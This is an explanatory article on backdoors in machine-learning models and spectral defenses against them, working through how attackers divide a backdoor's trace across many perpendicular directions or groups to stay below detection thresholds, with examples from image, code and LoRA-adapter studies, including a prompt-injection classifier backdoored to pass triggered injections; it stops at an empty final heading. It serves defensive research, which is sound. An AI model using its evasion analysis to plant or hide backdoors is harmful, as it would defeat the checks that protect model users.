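# Adaptive Attacks That Spread Hidden Behavior Below Spectral Detection Thresholds

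## Backdoors, spectra and attackers who know the defense

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. On other inputs the model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor. Planting a backdoor tends to leave one unusually strong direction in the model's activations or weights. Spectral defenses search for that direction, which they can do without knowing the trigger. They are named after the spectrum, the list of strengths that linear algebra assigns to a matrix's main directions. These defenses have done well against attackers who ignore them, but an attacker who knows about them can try to spread the backdoor's trace over many directions so that each is weak.

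### What a backdoor does

In the classic example of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a detector for US road signs on data that included stop signs with a small yellow square, the trigger, labeled as speed-limit signs. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the poisoned images, though accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

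Language models can also carry backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a few poisoned documents, which were altered to teach the backdoor. The backdoored models wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text, which is small enough to matter for spectral defenses.

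### Who controls the training

Attackers differ in how much of the training process they control. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker only supplies corrupted examples, and the victim trains the model. The attacker may still know the victim's network architecture and training algorithm, as *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes. The defender has the data and can examine every example.

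In model poisoning, the attacker trains the model and hands it over. Gu and colleagues consider a customer who outsources training and accepts the model if it scores well on held-out data. Their attacker may change the training procedure in any way or set the weights by hand. Today the usual channel is a public hub. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known one, counted more than 2 million public models in 2025, and its users increasingly publish fine-tuned models and adapters (small files that modify an existing model). *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a malicious adapter publisher who controls the data and the training and can test the adapter before release, but cannot alter the base model, which anyone can verify by its hash, or the software that the adapter's users run. Those users have all the weights but not the training data or the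 trigger.

An attacker who publishes an adapter can first run a known detector on it and keep adjusting it until it passes. An attacker who only poisons data has to predict how the examples will affect a model that someone else trains, perhaps by testing them on their own model. A publisher's success at evading detection is therefore weak evidence of what a data poisoner could achieve.

### Finding a stray cluster

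For any input, each layer of a network computes a vector of activations called a representation. These vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how a spectral test works.

In a set of 100 points in a plane, 90 form a round cloud centered on the origin, with variance 1 in every direction. The other ten form a round cluster with the same variance, centered on the point (4, 3), five units away. The covariance matrix records the variance along each axis, here 2.44 and 1.81, and how much the two coordinates vary together, here 1.08. An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The amount of stretch, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the points along that direction. The top eigenvector here is (0.8, 0.6), which points from the main cloud to the stray cluster, and its eigenvalue is 3.25. The eigenvalue in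 the perpendicular direction is 1, the same as it would be without the stray cluster.

A cluster that holds a share ε of the points and lies at distance d from the rest adds ε(1−ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two centers. Here the excess is 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25. The top eigenvector reveals which points are stray, even though computing it requires no labels. Each point's score is its squared distance from the overall mean along that eigenvector. Clean points score 1.25 on average and stray points 21.25. Tran and colleagues found poisoned training images in essentially this way.

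Singular value decomposition extends the idea to any matrix. It writes a matrix M as a sum of simple pieces,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the u's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the v's are likewise, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 give the strength of each piece. If the rows of M are the 100 points, measured from their mean, then the v's are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and each eigenvalue equals σ²/100. The singular values of the example are thus 18.0 and 10. The largest accounts for 64% of their total, a share known as the spectral concentration. With two singular values it can never fall below 50%.

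The attacker now moves half of the stray points to (−3, 4), which is also five units from the origin but at right angles to the first position.

| Cloud | Eigenvalues | Spectral concentration | Average score, clean points | Average score, stray points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stray points | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 1 | none |
| One stray cluster | 3.25 and 1 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| Two stray clusters at right angles | 2.25 and 2.13 | 0.51 | 1 | 13.5 |

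Neither direction now stands out, and the concentration is almost that of a clean cloud. The stray points still score high because a plane has only two perpendicular directions to spread them across. In a higher-dimensional space, an attacker could divide the same tenth of the points among ten perpendicular directions. No eigenvalue would then exceed 1.25, and the stray points would score 3.5 on average, compared with 1 for the clean ones. Each stray point would still lie five units out, and the total variance would be about as far above normal as before, so a defender who knows the normal total could still notice the excess.

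The share of poisoned examples also matters in the formula. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, that share was 0.00016%. A cluster making up the same share of a pooled data set would have to lie about 790 units away to add 1 to the variance. Tran and colleagues' method examines one label at a time, which makes the poisoned share much larger.

### Weight changes and LoRA adapters

The same decomposition applies to a model's weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weight matrices. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) analyzes the weight change ΔW, the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights. Given the same activation vector a, the fine-tuned and original layers produce outputs that differ by ΔW·a. Each piece σuvᵀ of ΔW takes the component of a along v, multiplies it by σ and adds the result to the output along u. A backdoor that links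 one trigger to one response might fit into a single piece with a large σ, so a spectral test on weights could work without any training data.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits how many pieces the weight change ΔW can have. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the base weights and learn ΔW as a product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. A full 4096 × 4096 weight change has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, the two matrices together have 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072 entries, or 1/128 as many. The file that stores them is called a LoRA adapter.

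At rank 16, ΔW has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so its spectral concentration cannot fall below 1/16, or about 0.06, however evenly an attacker balances them. This limits how far an attacker can spread the behavior within one matrix, but not how many matrices the attacker can use. The adapters in Lelle's experiments changed seven kinds of matrix, four in the attention part of the network and three in the feed-forward part.

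### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's chosen output. Lelle trained adapters to recognize prompt injections, texts that try to hijack an AI system's instructions, and planted a backdoor that made the classifier label injections carrying the trigger as benign. A clean adapter passed 1.7% of these triggered injections. An adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones passed 100%, and both adapters were 95.7% accurate on clean inputs. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 31%. Backdoors therefore vary in reliability, and an attacker might accept a less reliable one to leave a fainter trace.

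A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags, but the items vary between studies. Tran and colleagues score training examples, while Zhong and Raghunathan flag individual prompts, with a false positive rate below 1%. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues flag whole adapters. The same rate can create very different burdens. At 1%, testing 2 million clean models would produce 20,000 false alarms.

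AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored item above a random clean one. Suppose two backdoored adapters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored adapter scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector's AUROC can change a great deal from one population to the next. One weight statistic in Lelle's study had an AUROC of 1.000 on adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.65 on adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, although nobody had tried to evade it. AUROC also averages over every cutoff, whereas a hub has to pick one, so the share of backdoors caught at a fixed, low false positive rate is often more useful.

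### The adaptive attacker

All these measurements depend on which attacks the evaluators tried, including whether they tried adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defense. The standard definition comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an otherwise normal model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the attacker design the attack after the defense is fully specified, use knowledge of that defense, and be restricted only by the threat model. They examined nine then-recent defenses and got around six completely and one partially. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more, even though the designers of those defenses had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked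 against all thirteen.

Those results concern a different kind of attack, and the failure rates need not carry over to backdoors, but the attacker's advantage does. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one working attack is enough to refute a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A defense that survives its own designers' best attempt has passed a fairly weak test. The threat model still limits the attacker, since even a data poisoner who knows every detail of a weight-based detector cannot edit the weights directly.

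### From training data to weight changes

The focus of spectral defenses and the attacks against them has shifted from training data to representations to weight changes. In 2018, Tran and colleagues cleaned training data by discarding examples with high spectral scores. From about 2020 to 2023, attackers mainly looked for ways to make the representations of triggered inputs overlap with those of clean ones. The focus has increasingly moved to weight changes since 2024, beginning with *PEFTGuard*, in which Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognize backdoored adapters from their weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this latest shift in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They tested 12 attacks designed to be inconspicuous in inputs or representations against 17 defenses, and found that defenses that examine a model's parameters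 could still defeat them.

Can an attacker divide the trace until no test detects it, and what would the attacker lose by doing so? In the plane, moving half of the stray points had no downside because the points served no function. The pieces of a real backdoor, however, must still combine into one response when the trigger arrives. Dividing them might make the backdoor less reliable, harm the model's ordinary performance, require more poisoned examples, or shift the trace to a quantity that another test measures. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose detector made no errors on their test adapters, assumed that the attacker was unaware of it. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could spread the malicious update across matrices or singular directions. They expect the added stealth to make the attack less effective, but they did not measure this tradeoff.

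## Spectral signatures in poisoned training data

Tran and colleagues showed that their method of cleaning training data removes simple backdoors from image classifiers, and they expected attackers to have trouble avoiding the signal it detects. Later researchers found attacks that the method misses, including several designed to evade other defenses.

### Why training amplifies a trigger

If an attacker labels triggered images of planes as birds, the images labeled "bird" include both real birds and mislabeled planes. The two groups are hard to tell apart in the raw pixels, because a trigger of a few pixels is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between photographs. Tran and colleagues tried their test directly on the pixels and found the signal too weak to detect.

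When a picture of a plane is labeled "bird", nothing in the image except the trigger suggests that label. The trigger predicts it almost perfectly, so training strengthens the activations that respond to the trigger. By the later layers, the poisoned images form a cluster some distance from the real birds. This argument is intuitive rather than proven, and it requires that the label conflict with the rest of the image and that training can change the representation.

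Even in the later layers, a crude statistic is not enough to separate poisoned images from clean ones. In a class of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, projecting the representation vectors onto the top singular vector separated the two groups, but projecting them onto a random direction did not, and the vectors' lengths overlapped substantially between the groups.

### The algorithm

The defender needs the training data and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. The procedure then has five steps:

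1. Train a network on all the data, poisoned examples included.
2. For each class, compute the representation of every example at a chosen late layer and subtract the class mean.
3. Stack the centered vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, the direction along which the examples vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto v, and discard the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the upper bound.
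5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The procedure ranks the examples in every class and discards the highest-ranked ones, without deciding whether the class contains poison. With ten classes and a bound of 250 poisoned images, the defender discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Removing them from a data set of about 50,000 images left the retrained networks about as accurate on clean images as before.

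### How large the shift must be

Tran and colleagues also worked out when this ranking must succeed. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class. They call the clean and poisoned examples ε-spectrally separable if there is a distance t from the overall mean along v such that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie beyond t and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie within it. When 5% of a class is poisoned, this means that more than 95% of the poisoned examples and fewer than 5% of the clean ones lie beyond t.

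Their main lemma gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and that the two group means lie a distance d apart. If

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the groups are ε-spectrally separable.

The proof starts from the earlier formula for the points in the plane. The gap between the means adds ε(1−ε)d² to the variance along the line that joins them, while the spread within the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction. Once d² reaches 6σ²/ε, the gap dominates, and the top singular vector v must point roughly along that line. The squared gap along v is still at least two-thirds of d², so the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart in that direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean along v, so the groups barely overlap.

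The required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks, from about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned to 11σ at 5% and 24.5σ at 1%. The lemma describes whole distributions, and a finite sample needs a somewhat larger gap. An attacker can therefore escape the guarantee by using fewer poisoned examples or by shifting their representations less, but the attack may still be detectable. The single stray cluster in the plane held 10% of the points and lay only 5σ away, short of the required 7.7σ, yet the top eigenvector pointed at it.

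### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. For each of eight pairs of classes, they marked 250 or 500 images from the first class with a colored pixel or a small shape and added them to the training data labeled as the second class. The table gives their main results with 250 poisoned images, ordered by how well the backdoor worked before the defense.

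| Target class | Attack success before defense | Poisoned images left, of 250 | Attack success after retraining | Same error in a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird (second attack) | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat (second attack) | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
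| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The backdoors that worked best were also the easiest to remove, and this pattern largely holds in the fuller results, which cover 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images. The defense missed at most one poisoned image in each of the twelve attacks that succeeded at least 95% of the time, and between 1 and 57 in each of the six that succeeded less than 90% of the time. This is some evidence that a fainter trace comes with a less reliable backdoor, although nobody in these experiments was trying to weaken the trace.

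The first row also shows that the defender does not need to find every poisoned image. The 57 that remained were too few for the new network to learn the backdoor.

For two attacks, the researchers measured how the poison changed the singular values. When they added triggered cars to the images labeled "cat", the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. When they added triggered planes to the images labeled "bird", the largest rose from 1,194 to 1,613 and the second from 1,116 to 1,207. They don't give the number of poisoned images used for these measurements, but they note that 250 were too few to implant these two backdoors reliably and 500 were enough.

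To test whether a class with more natural variety hides the poison better, they merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and poisoned it with cars. The defense found every poisoned image. When they instead labeled triggered pets as cars, it missed at most six poisoned images.

An attacker can escape detection without eliminating the spectral signature. The signature only has to be weak enough, or far enough from the top singular vector, that the poisoned examples do not rank near the top. Tran and colleagues concluded that an attacker who wanted to escape detection altogether would have to do more, either by "ruling out the existence of spectral signatures" or by showing that backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, "will never create them". But neither the lemma nor the experiments show that every working backdoor leaves a strong signature.

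### Whitening the data

The top singular vector is the direction of greatest variance, whatever the cause. If clean images of birds vary greatly in their backgrounds, for example, the top singular vector can reflect that variation instead of the poison.

Suppose again that the data is two-dimensional, but that clean points have variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and a tenth of all the points form a stray cluster of the same shape five units higher. The cluster adds 2.25 to the vertical variance, raising it to only 3.25. The top eigenvector is therefore still horizontal, and the stray points score no higher along it than the clean ones. Dividing every horizontal coordinate by 3 fixes this. The clean points then have variance 1 in both directions, the top eigenvector is vertical, and the stray points score 21.25 on average against 1.25 for the clean ones, as they did in the round cloud.

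Statisticians call this rescaling whitening. The defender has to whiten with the covariance of the clean examples without knowing which examples are clean. Using the covariance of all the points would give every direction a variance of 1 and erase the signature. SPECTRE, a defense from 2021, uses a robust estimator that approximates the clean mean and covariance even when a small share of the data is corrupt. It then scores the whitened examples on many directions, giving the most weight to those where the variance is still too high.

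The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and SPECTRE's designers had 4,096 dimensions but only about 5,000 images per class. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the directions of greatest variance before whitening, and automatically chooses how many to keep. If it keeps too few, it may discard the direction that separates the poison before whitening can reveal it.

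SPECTRE improved most on the original method when there were few poisoned images. With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the original method removed the backdoor when the class held 512 or more poisoned images, but failed when it held between 64 and 256. In that range it discarded clean images and left most of the poisoned ones, so the retrained model was more vulnerable than one trained with no defense. SPECTRE removed the backdoor throughout the range.

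Its designers also tested a simple form of spreading, which divides the poisoned images into groups with different triggers. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the original method, which checks a single direction, removed 94% of the poisoned images when they all shared one trigger. With two groups, it missed most of them, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. Whitening, which removes the natural variation before the test, made the signature detectable again, even with three groups totaling only 125 poisoned images.

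*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that filtering with SPECTRE reduces the poisoned share of the data if clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution and the distance between the two is large enough relative to the variance of the poisoned group. The paper also describes a weakness in every filter of this kind. In federated learning, many clients jointly train one model without sharing their data, often over a long period, and each round of filtering misses some poisoned examples. After enough rounds, the attack success rate approached 100% under every existing defense in the comparison, although it rose most slowly under SPECTRE. A few missed examples may do no harm in a single training run, as with the 57 images above, but they can accumulate when training is continual.

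SPECTRE's performance also varies between data sets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests it on backdoors in distilled data, where a small synthetic set of images replaces a large training set. When given the class to examine, SPECTRE could separate the backdoored images made from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but its accuracy on STL10, another image set, never exceeded 50%.

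### Poisoned images with plausible labels

The amplification argument assumes mislabeled examples. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) used correctly labeled ones to fool human reviewers. Their poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and contain no visible trigger. They resemble triggered images of another class only in the network's representation. The victim downloads a pretrained network and, in the main experiments, retrains only its last layer.

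The researchers mixed 100 poisoned images with 800 clean ones and specified which class the spectral defense should search. The defense discarded the 135 images with the highest scores. In eight of ten pairs of classes, it discarded no poisoned images. In the other two pairs, it discarded 8 and 55 of the 100. Discarding 135 of the 900 images at random would have removed 15 poisoned ones on average, so in most pairs the defense did worse than chance. The poisoned images were apparently less extreme along the top singular vector than many clean ones.

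Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the small separation between the poisoned images and the clean images of the target class. The frozen layers probably also contributed, since training cannot amplify a trigger in a representation it does not change.

On CIFAR-10, the attack was weaker than the simple ones. The network misclassified about 56% of triggered images, even though the attacker had added one poisoned image for every eight clean ones. The attack also became less effective when the victim retrained more of the network. In a variant of the experiment, retraining three layers instead of one cut the misclassification rate from about 50% to 35%.

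### Attacks on code models

Spectral signatures have had mixed results on models trained on code. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied models that summarize a function in plain English or predict its name. They poisoned 5% of the training data with one of three kinds of trigger. The first was a fixed piece of code that never runs, and the second was similar code that varied at random. The third made a different small change to each program, which kept the poisoned examples from clustering.

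When the defender discarded exactly as many examples as the attacker had poisoned, the spectral defense found about 95% of the poisoned examples with fixed or randomly varied triggers on the summary task, but only 1.4% of those with program-specific triggers. On the naming task, it found 89% of those with fixed triggers, 75% with randomly varied triggers and 30% with program-specific triggers. Yang and colleagues wanted their attack to escape automatic tools and human reviewers in general, but it affects the representations much as an attacker targeting the spectrum would want.

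Poison was often harder to detect when it made up less of the data, as the lemma would suggest. On the summary task, the defense found 89% of the randomly varied triggers when they made up 5% of the data and none when they made up 0.5%. But it still found 89% of the fixed triggers at 0.5%.

A high detection rate can be misleading. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) poisoned a code-completion model so that it would suggest insecure code in certain files. The spectral defense at first seemed to work fairly well, since discarding 2% of the data removed more than half of the poisoned files in all but one attack.

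When the researchers looked at individual files, they found that a file's score did not depend on whether it contained the trigger. Altered files scored about the same as the unaltered originals, and some harmless files that contained the trigger text scored very low. The researchers had made many of the poisoned files by copying the same few originals, so they built a poisoned data set with almost no near-duplicates and ran the defense again. Discarding 2% of the data now removed about 1.6% of the poisoned files, slightly fewer than random removal would, and the defender had to discard 86% of the data to catch 80% of them.

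Near-duplicates form a tight cluster that a spectral test responds to, whether or not they carry a trigger. In this case, an attacker could erase most of the signal by writing more varied examples. Without duplicates, two of the six attacks lost much of their effectiveness, while the other four inserted the insecure code in 46% to 64% of completions. Rubel and colleagues examined only the model's last hidden layer, and another layer might have revealed more.

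### How many singular vectors to use

The original method uses only the top singular vector, but a defender can score examples on several. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of using more vectors depends on the attack. Against randomly varied triggers on the naming task, going from one vector to three raised the detection rate from 41% to 92%. Against program-specific triggers on the summary task, with a larger removal budget, the same change lowered it from 15% to 2%. Rubel and colleagues got nearly the same result with anywhere from one to ten vectors.

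In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 versions of the defense, varying the number of vectors, the model that computes the representations and the amount of data removed. They ran each version against nine attacks on code summarization, then retrained the model to see whether the backdoor had survived. Without a defense, all nine attacks succeeded every time. The table shows the average attack success rate after the defense.

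| Share of data poisoned | 1 to 3 singular vectors | 10 to 50 singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

At 1% poisoning, using more vectors took the defense from almost complete failure to frequent success. This is probably because so little poison adds less variance than the data's natural variation, so its signature ranks below the first few singular vectors. At 5% and 10%, using fewer vectors worked slightly better, but the differences are well within the margins of error, and most backdoors survived either way.

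The usual setting of ten vectors was not the best choice against six of the nine attacks. In the most extreme case, randomly varied triggers at a 5% poisoning rate, it left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best version of the defense cut it to 4.3%. No version helped much against the same triggers at 10%. In a smaller test with 1% poison on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer code model with 1.5 billion parameters, moving from 10 vectors to 50 cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 50% and another from 25% to 12.5%, but a fixed trigger still worked every time.

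Yang and colleagues had earlier found that program-specific backdoors usually survived filtering and that simpler ones mostly did not. Le and colleagues found the reverse at the same 5% poisoning rate, using the usual setting. The program-specific backdoor disappeared, while the two simpler ones still worked at least 98% of the time. The studies used different numbers of vectors, so neither result shows that one kind of trigger is stealthier in general.

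Finding more of the poisoned examples does not always disable the backdoor. Across all the experiments by Le and colleagues, the share of poisoned examples found was only weakly related to whether the defense worked (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better guide, at 0.76. Calculating either share requires knowing which examples are poisoned, and a real defender does not know this. The best number of vectors also depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which the attacker chooses.

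## What it means to be below a detection threshold

Several of the attacks above got past a spectral defense because their signatures were too weak to detect. A signature can be too weak by any of four limits, and an attack may fall below one while staying far above another.

| Limit | Meaning | If the signal is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition in a proof | A particular method must succeed above this strength | The method loses its guarantee but may still work |
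| Random-matrix limit | The signal's eigenvalue separates from those of the noise | The largest eigenvalue looks the same as in clean data, but other tests may work |
| Limit of any test | Some test, however slow, becomes reliable | No test is reliable, though some may beat guessing |
| Limit of any efficient test | Some test that runs in a practical amount of time becomes reliable | A reliable test may exist, but nobody could run it |

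The 6σ²/ε lemma for poisoned training data belongs in the first row. Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimize them, so the defense would probably still catch an attack just below 6σ²/ε, even though the proof doesn't cover it.

### When an eigenvalue emerges from noise

An idealized example helps distinguish the limits. Suppose a class has n = 5,000 examples, each representation has d = 64 coordinates, and clean examples follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² = 1 in every direction. Real representations are much less regular.

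Even without poison, the measured eigenvalues would not all equal 1, because some directions vary more than others by chance. When d and n are both large, the eigenvalues of pure noise fill the interval from σ²(1 − √(d/n))² to σ²(1 + √(d/n))², here 0.79 to 1.24. The eigenvalues in this interval form the bulk.

Now suppose that one direction has extra variance s, which statisticians call a spike. The true variance in that direction is σ² + s. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out when such a spike becomes visible. The largest measured eigenvalue leaves the bulk only if

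s > σ²√(d/n).

Below this limit, the eigenvalue stays at the upper edge of the bulk, as if there were no spike. Above it, the eigenvalue settles near (σ² + s)(1 + σ²d/(sn)). Baik and colleagues proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that the same limit holds for real-valued data, which Baik and Silverstein confirmed in 2006.

In the example, the limit is √(64/5,000) = 0.113. An eigenvalue that has barely emerged does little to help find poisoned examples, because its eigenvector is still mostly noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived how closely the eigenvector aligns with the true signal direction. The last column of the table gives the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they align perfectly and 0 when they are at right angles.

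| Spike | Largest measured eigenvalue | Agreement of top eigenvector with spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 1.63 | 0.94 |
| 5.70 | 6.72 | 0.997 |

The true variance is easy to confuse with the measured one. *EigenTrack* (2025), which uses spectra to detect hallucinations in language models, treats a true eigenvalue above σ²(1 + √(d/n)) as equivalent to one above σ²(1 + √(d/n))². The first expression is the limit for the true variance, 1.11 in the example, and the second is the edge of the measured bulk, 1.24. A true variance of 1.20 lies between them and produces a measured eigenvalue of 1.28, which is above the bulk. The paper also calls signals below the limit "statistically indistinguishable from noise", which is true of their largest eigenvalue but not of the data as a whole.

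The limit depends on the defender as well as the attacker. Quadrupling the number of examples would halve it. Reducing the number of dimensions also lowers it, if the remaining dimensions still contain the signal. With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples, the limit would be 0.91, eight times as high as with 64 dimensions. This is another reason for SPECTRE to discard most dimensions before it looks for poison.

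### The same limit for weight matrices

The calculation carries over to singular values. Take an m × n matrix of independent noise with standard deviation τ, and add a piece θuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's result implies that the largest singular value leaves the noise when θ exceeds about

τ(mn)^(1/4).

The largest singular value of the noise alone is about τ(√m + √n), which is 128τ for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. An added piece becomes detectable in the spectrum once its own strength passes 64τ, so an attacker cannot hide it just by keeping it weaker than the largest singular value of the noise.

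*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) applies the same formula to the signals that arise as a network trains. Even the weakest signal in its experiments was at least 20 times as strong as the random-matrix limit, so the limit had no practical effect. Noisier training or smaller layers could bring signals closer to it.

Real weights also violate the assumption of independent noise. Nearly all the singular values of a low-rank LoRA adapter are zero, so it has no bulk of noise for a backdoor to stand out from. Fully trained matrices have a bulk, but training also creates strong directions that have legitimate uses. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, argue that an eigenvalue above the random-matrix limit could come from either a learned feature or a backdoor, and that there is no general way to tell which. Crossing that limit is therefore weak evidence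 of an attack on a model's weights. A defender learns more by comparing the model with clean models of the same kind.

### Two senses of spreading

An attacker can "spread" a backdoor's effect on the representations in two ways, and only one of them changes the spectrum.

The first way to spread the shift is to divide it among many coordinates. Suppose that a fraction ε = 0.05 of the examples in the class carry a trigger, which moves their representations by a vector Δ with squared length 120. This adds the matrix ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7. If Δ lies along one coordinate, the variance of that coordinate rises by 5.7. If Δ is spread evenly over all 64 coordinates, each variance rises by only 0.09, but the coordinates now vary together. The eigenvalue is still 5.7, because the two cases differ only by a rotation of the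 axes, which leaves eigenvalues unchanged. A defender who checks coordinates one at a time might miss the spread-out shift, but spreading it this way would not hide it from a spectral test.

The second way is to give different groups of poisoned examples different shifts. The single large eigenvalue then splits into several smaller ones, as with the two stray clusters in the plane. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021) tested such attacks with two and three groups. With 500 poisoned images in total and no defense, the attack succeeded 94% of the time with one group and 99% with two or three, so dividing the images did not make the backdoor less reliable. With 125 images, the results were erratic, with success rates of 63% for one group, 11% for two and 62% for three. These tests do not show how reliability changes with dozens of groups.

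### Dividing one attack into many groups

In the idealized class, 250 of the 5,000 examples (5%) are poisoned. Their squared shift is 120, exactly what the lemma requires (6/0.05 = 120). In the table, the attacker divides the poisoned examples into equal groups whose shifts are as long as before but perpendicular to one another.

| Groups | Examples per group | Size of each spike | Total excess variance |
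|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 5.7 | 5.70 |
| 10 | 25 | about 0.6 | 5.97 |
| 54 | 4.6 on average | about 0.11 | 5.99 |
| 64 | 3.9 on average | about 0.09 | 6.00 |

With ten groups, each group holds 0.5% of the examples and adds a spike of about 0.005 × 120 = 0.6. The lemma no longer applies, because it requires a squared shift of 1,200 for a group this small, ten times the actual value. But the spike is still more than five times the random-matrix limit of 0.113 and would produce a measured eigenvalue of about 1.63, well above the noise at 1.24.

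Noticing the attack is easier than finding the poisoned examples. The ten spikes are almost equal, so the top eigenvector is an arbitrary mixture of the ten shifts. A group whose shift is nearly perpendicular to that mixture gets low scores. A defender who summed the scores along all ten directions would catch these groups too, because poisoned examples would average 130 and clean ones 10.

The attacker would need more than about 53 groups to bring every spike below the random-matrix limit, since 6/53 is 0.113. The network would then have to learn a separate trigger for each group from only four or five examples, and even the 57 images left in one of Tran and colleagues' experiments were too few.

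The attacker could make learning easier by having the groups share some features, but then their shifts would no longer be perpendicular. Even if every pair among 54 shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.01, their common component would create a spike of 0.16, which is above the limit again.

The limit also becomes unreliable with so many groups. Baik and colleagues assume that the number of spikes stays fixed as the matrix grows, but 54 spikes in 64 dimensions are too many to treat as a few exceptions to background noise. Together they raise the noise level, so the largest measured eigenvalue would be about 1.35 instead of 1.24, even though no single spike passes the limit. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) points to a separate version of the theory for when the number of signal directions grows with the size of the network.

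### What no test can detect

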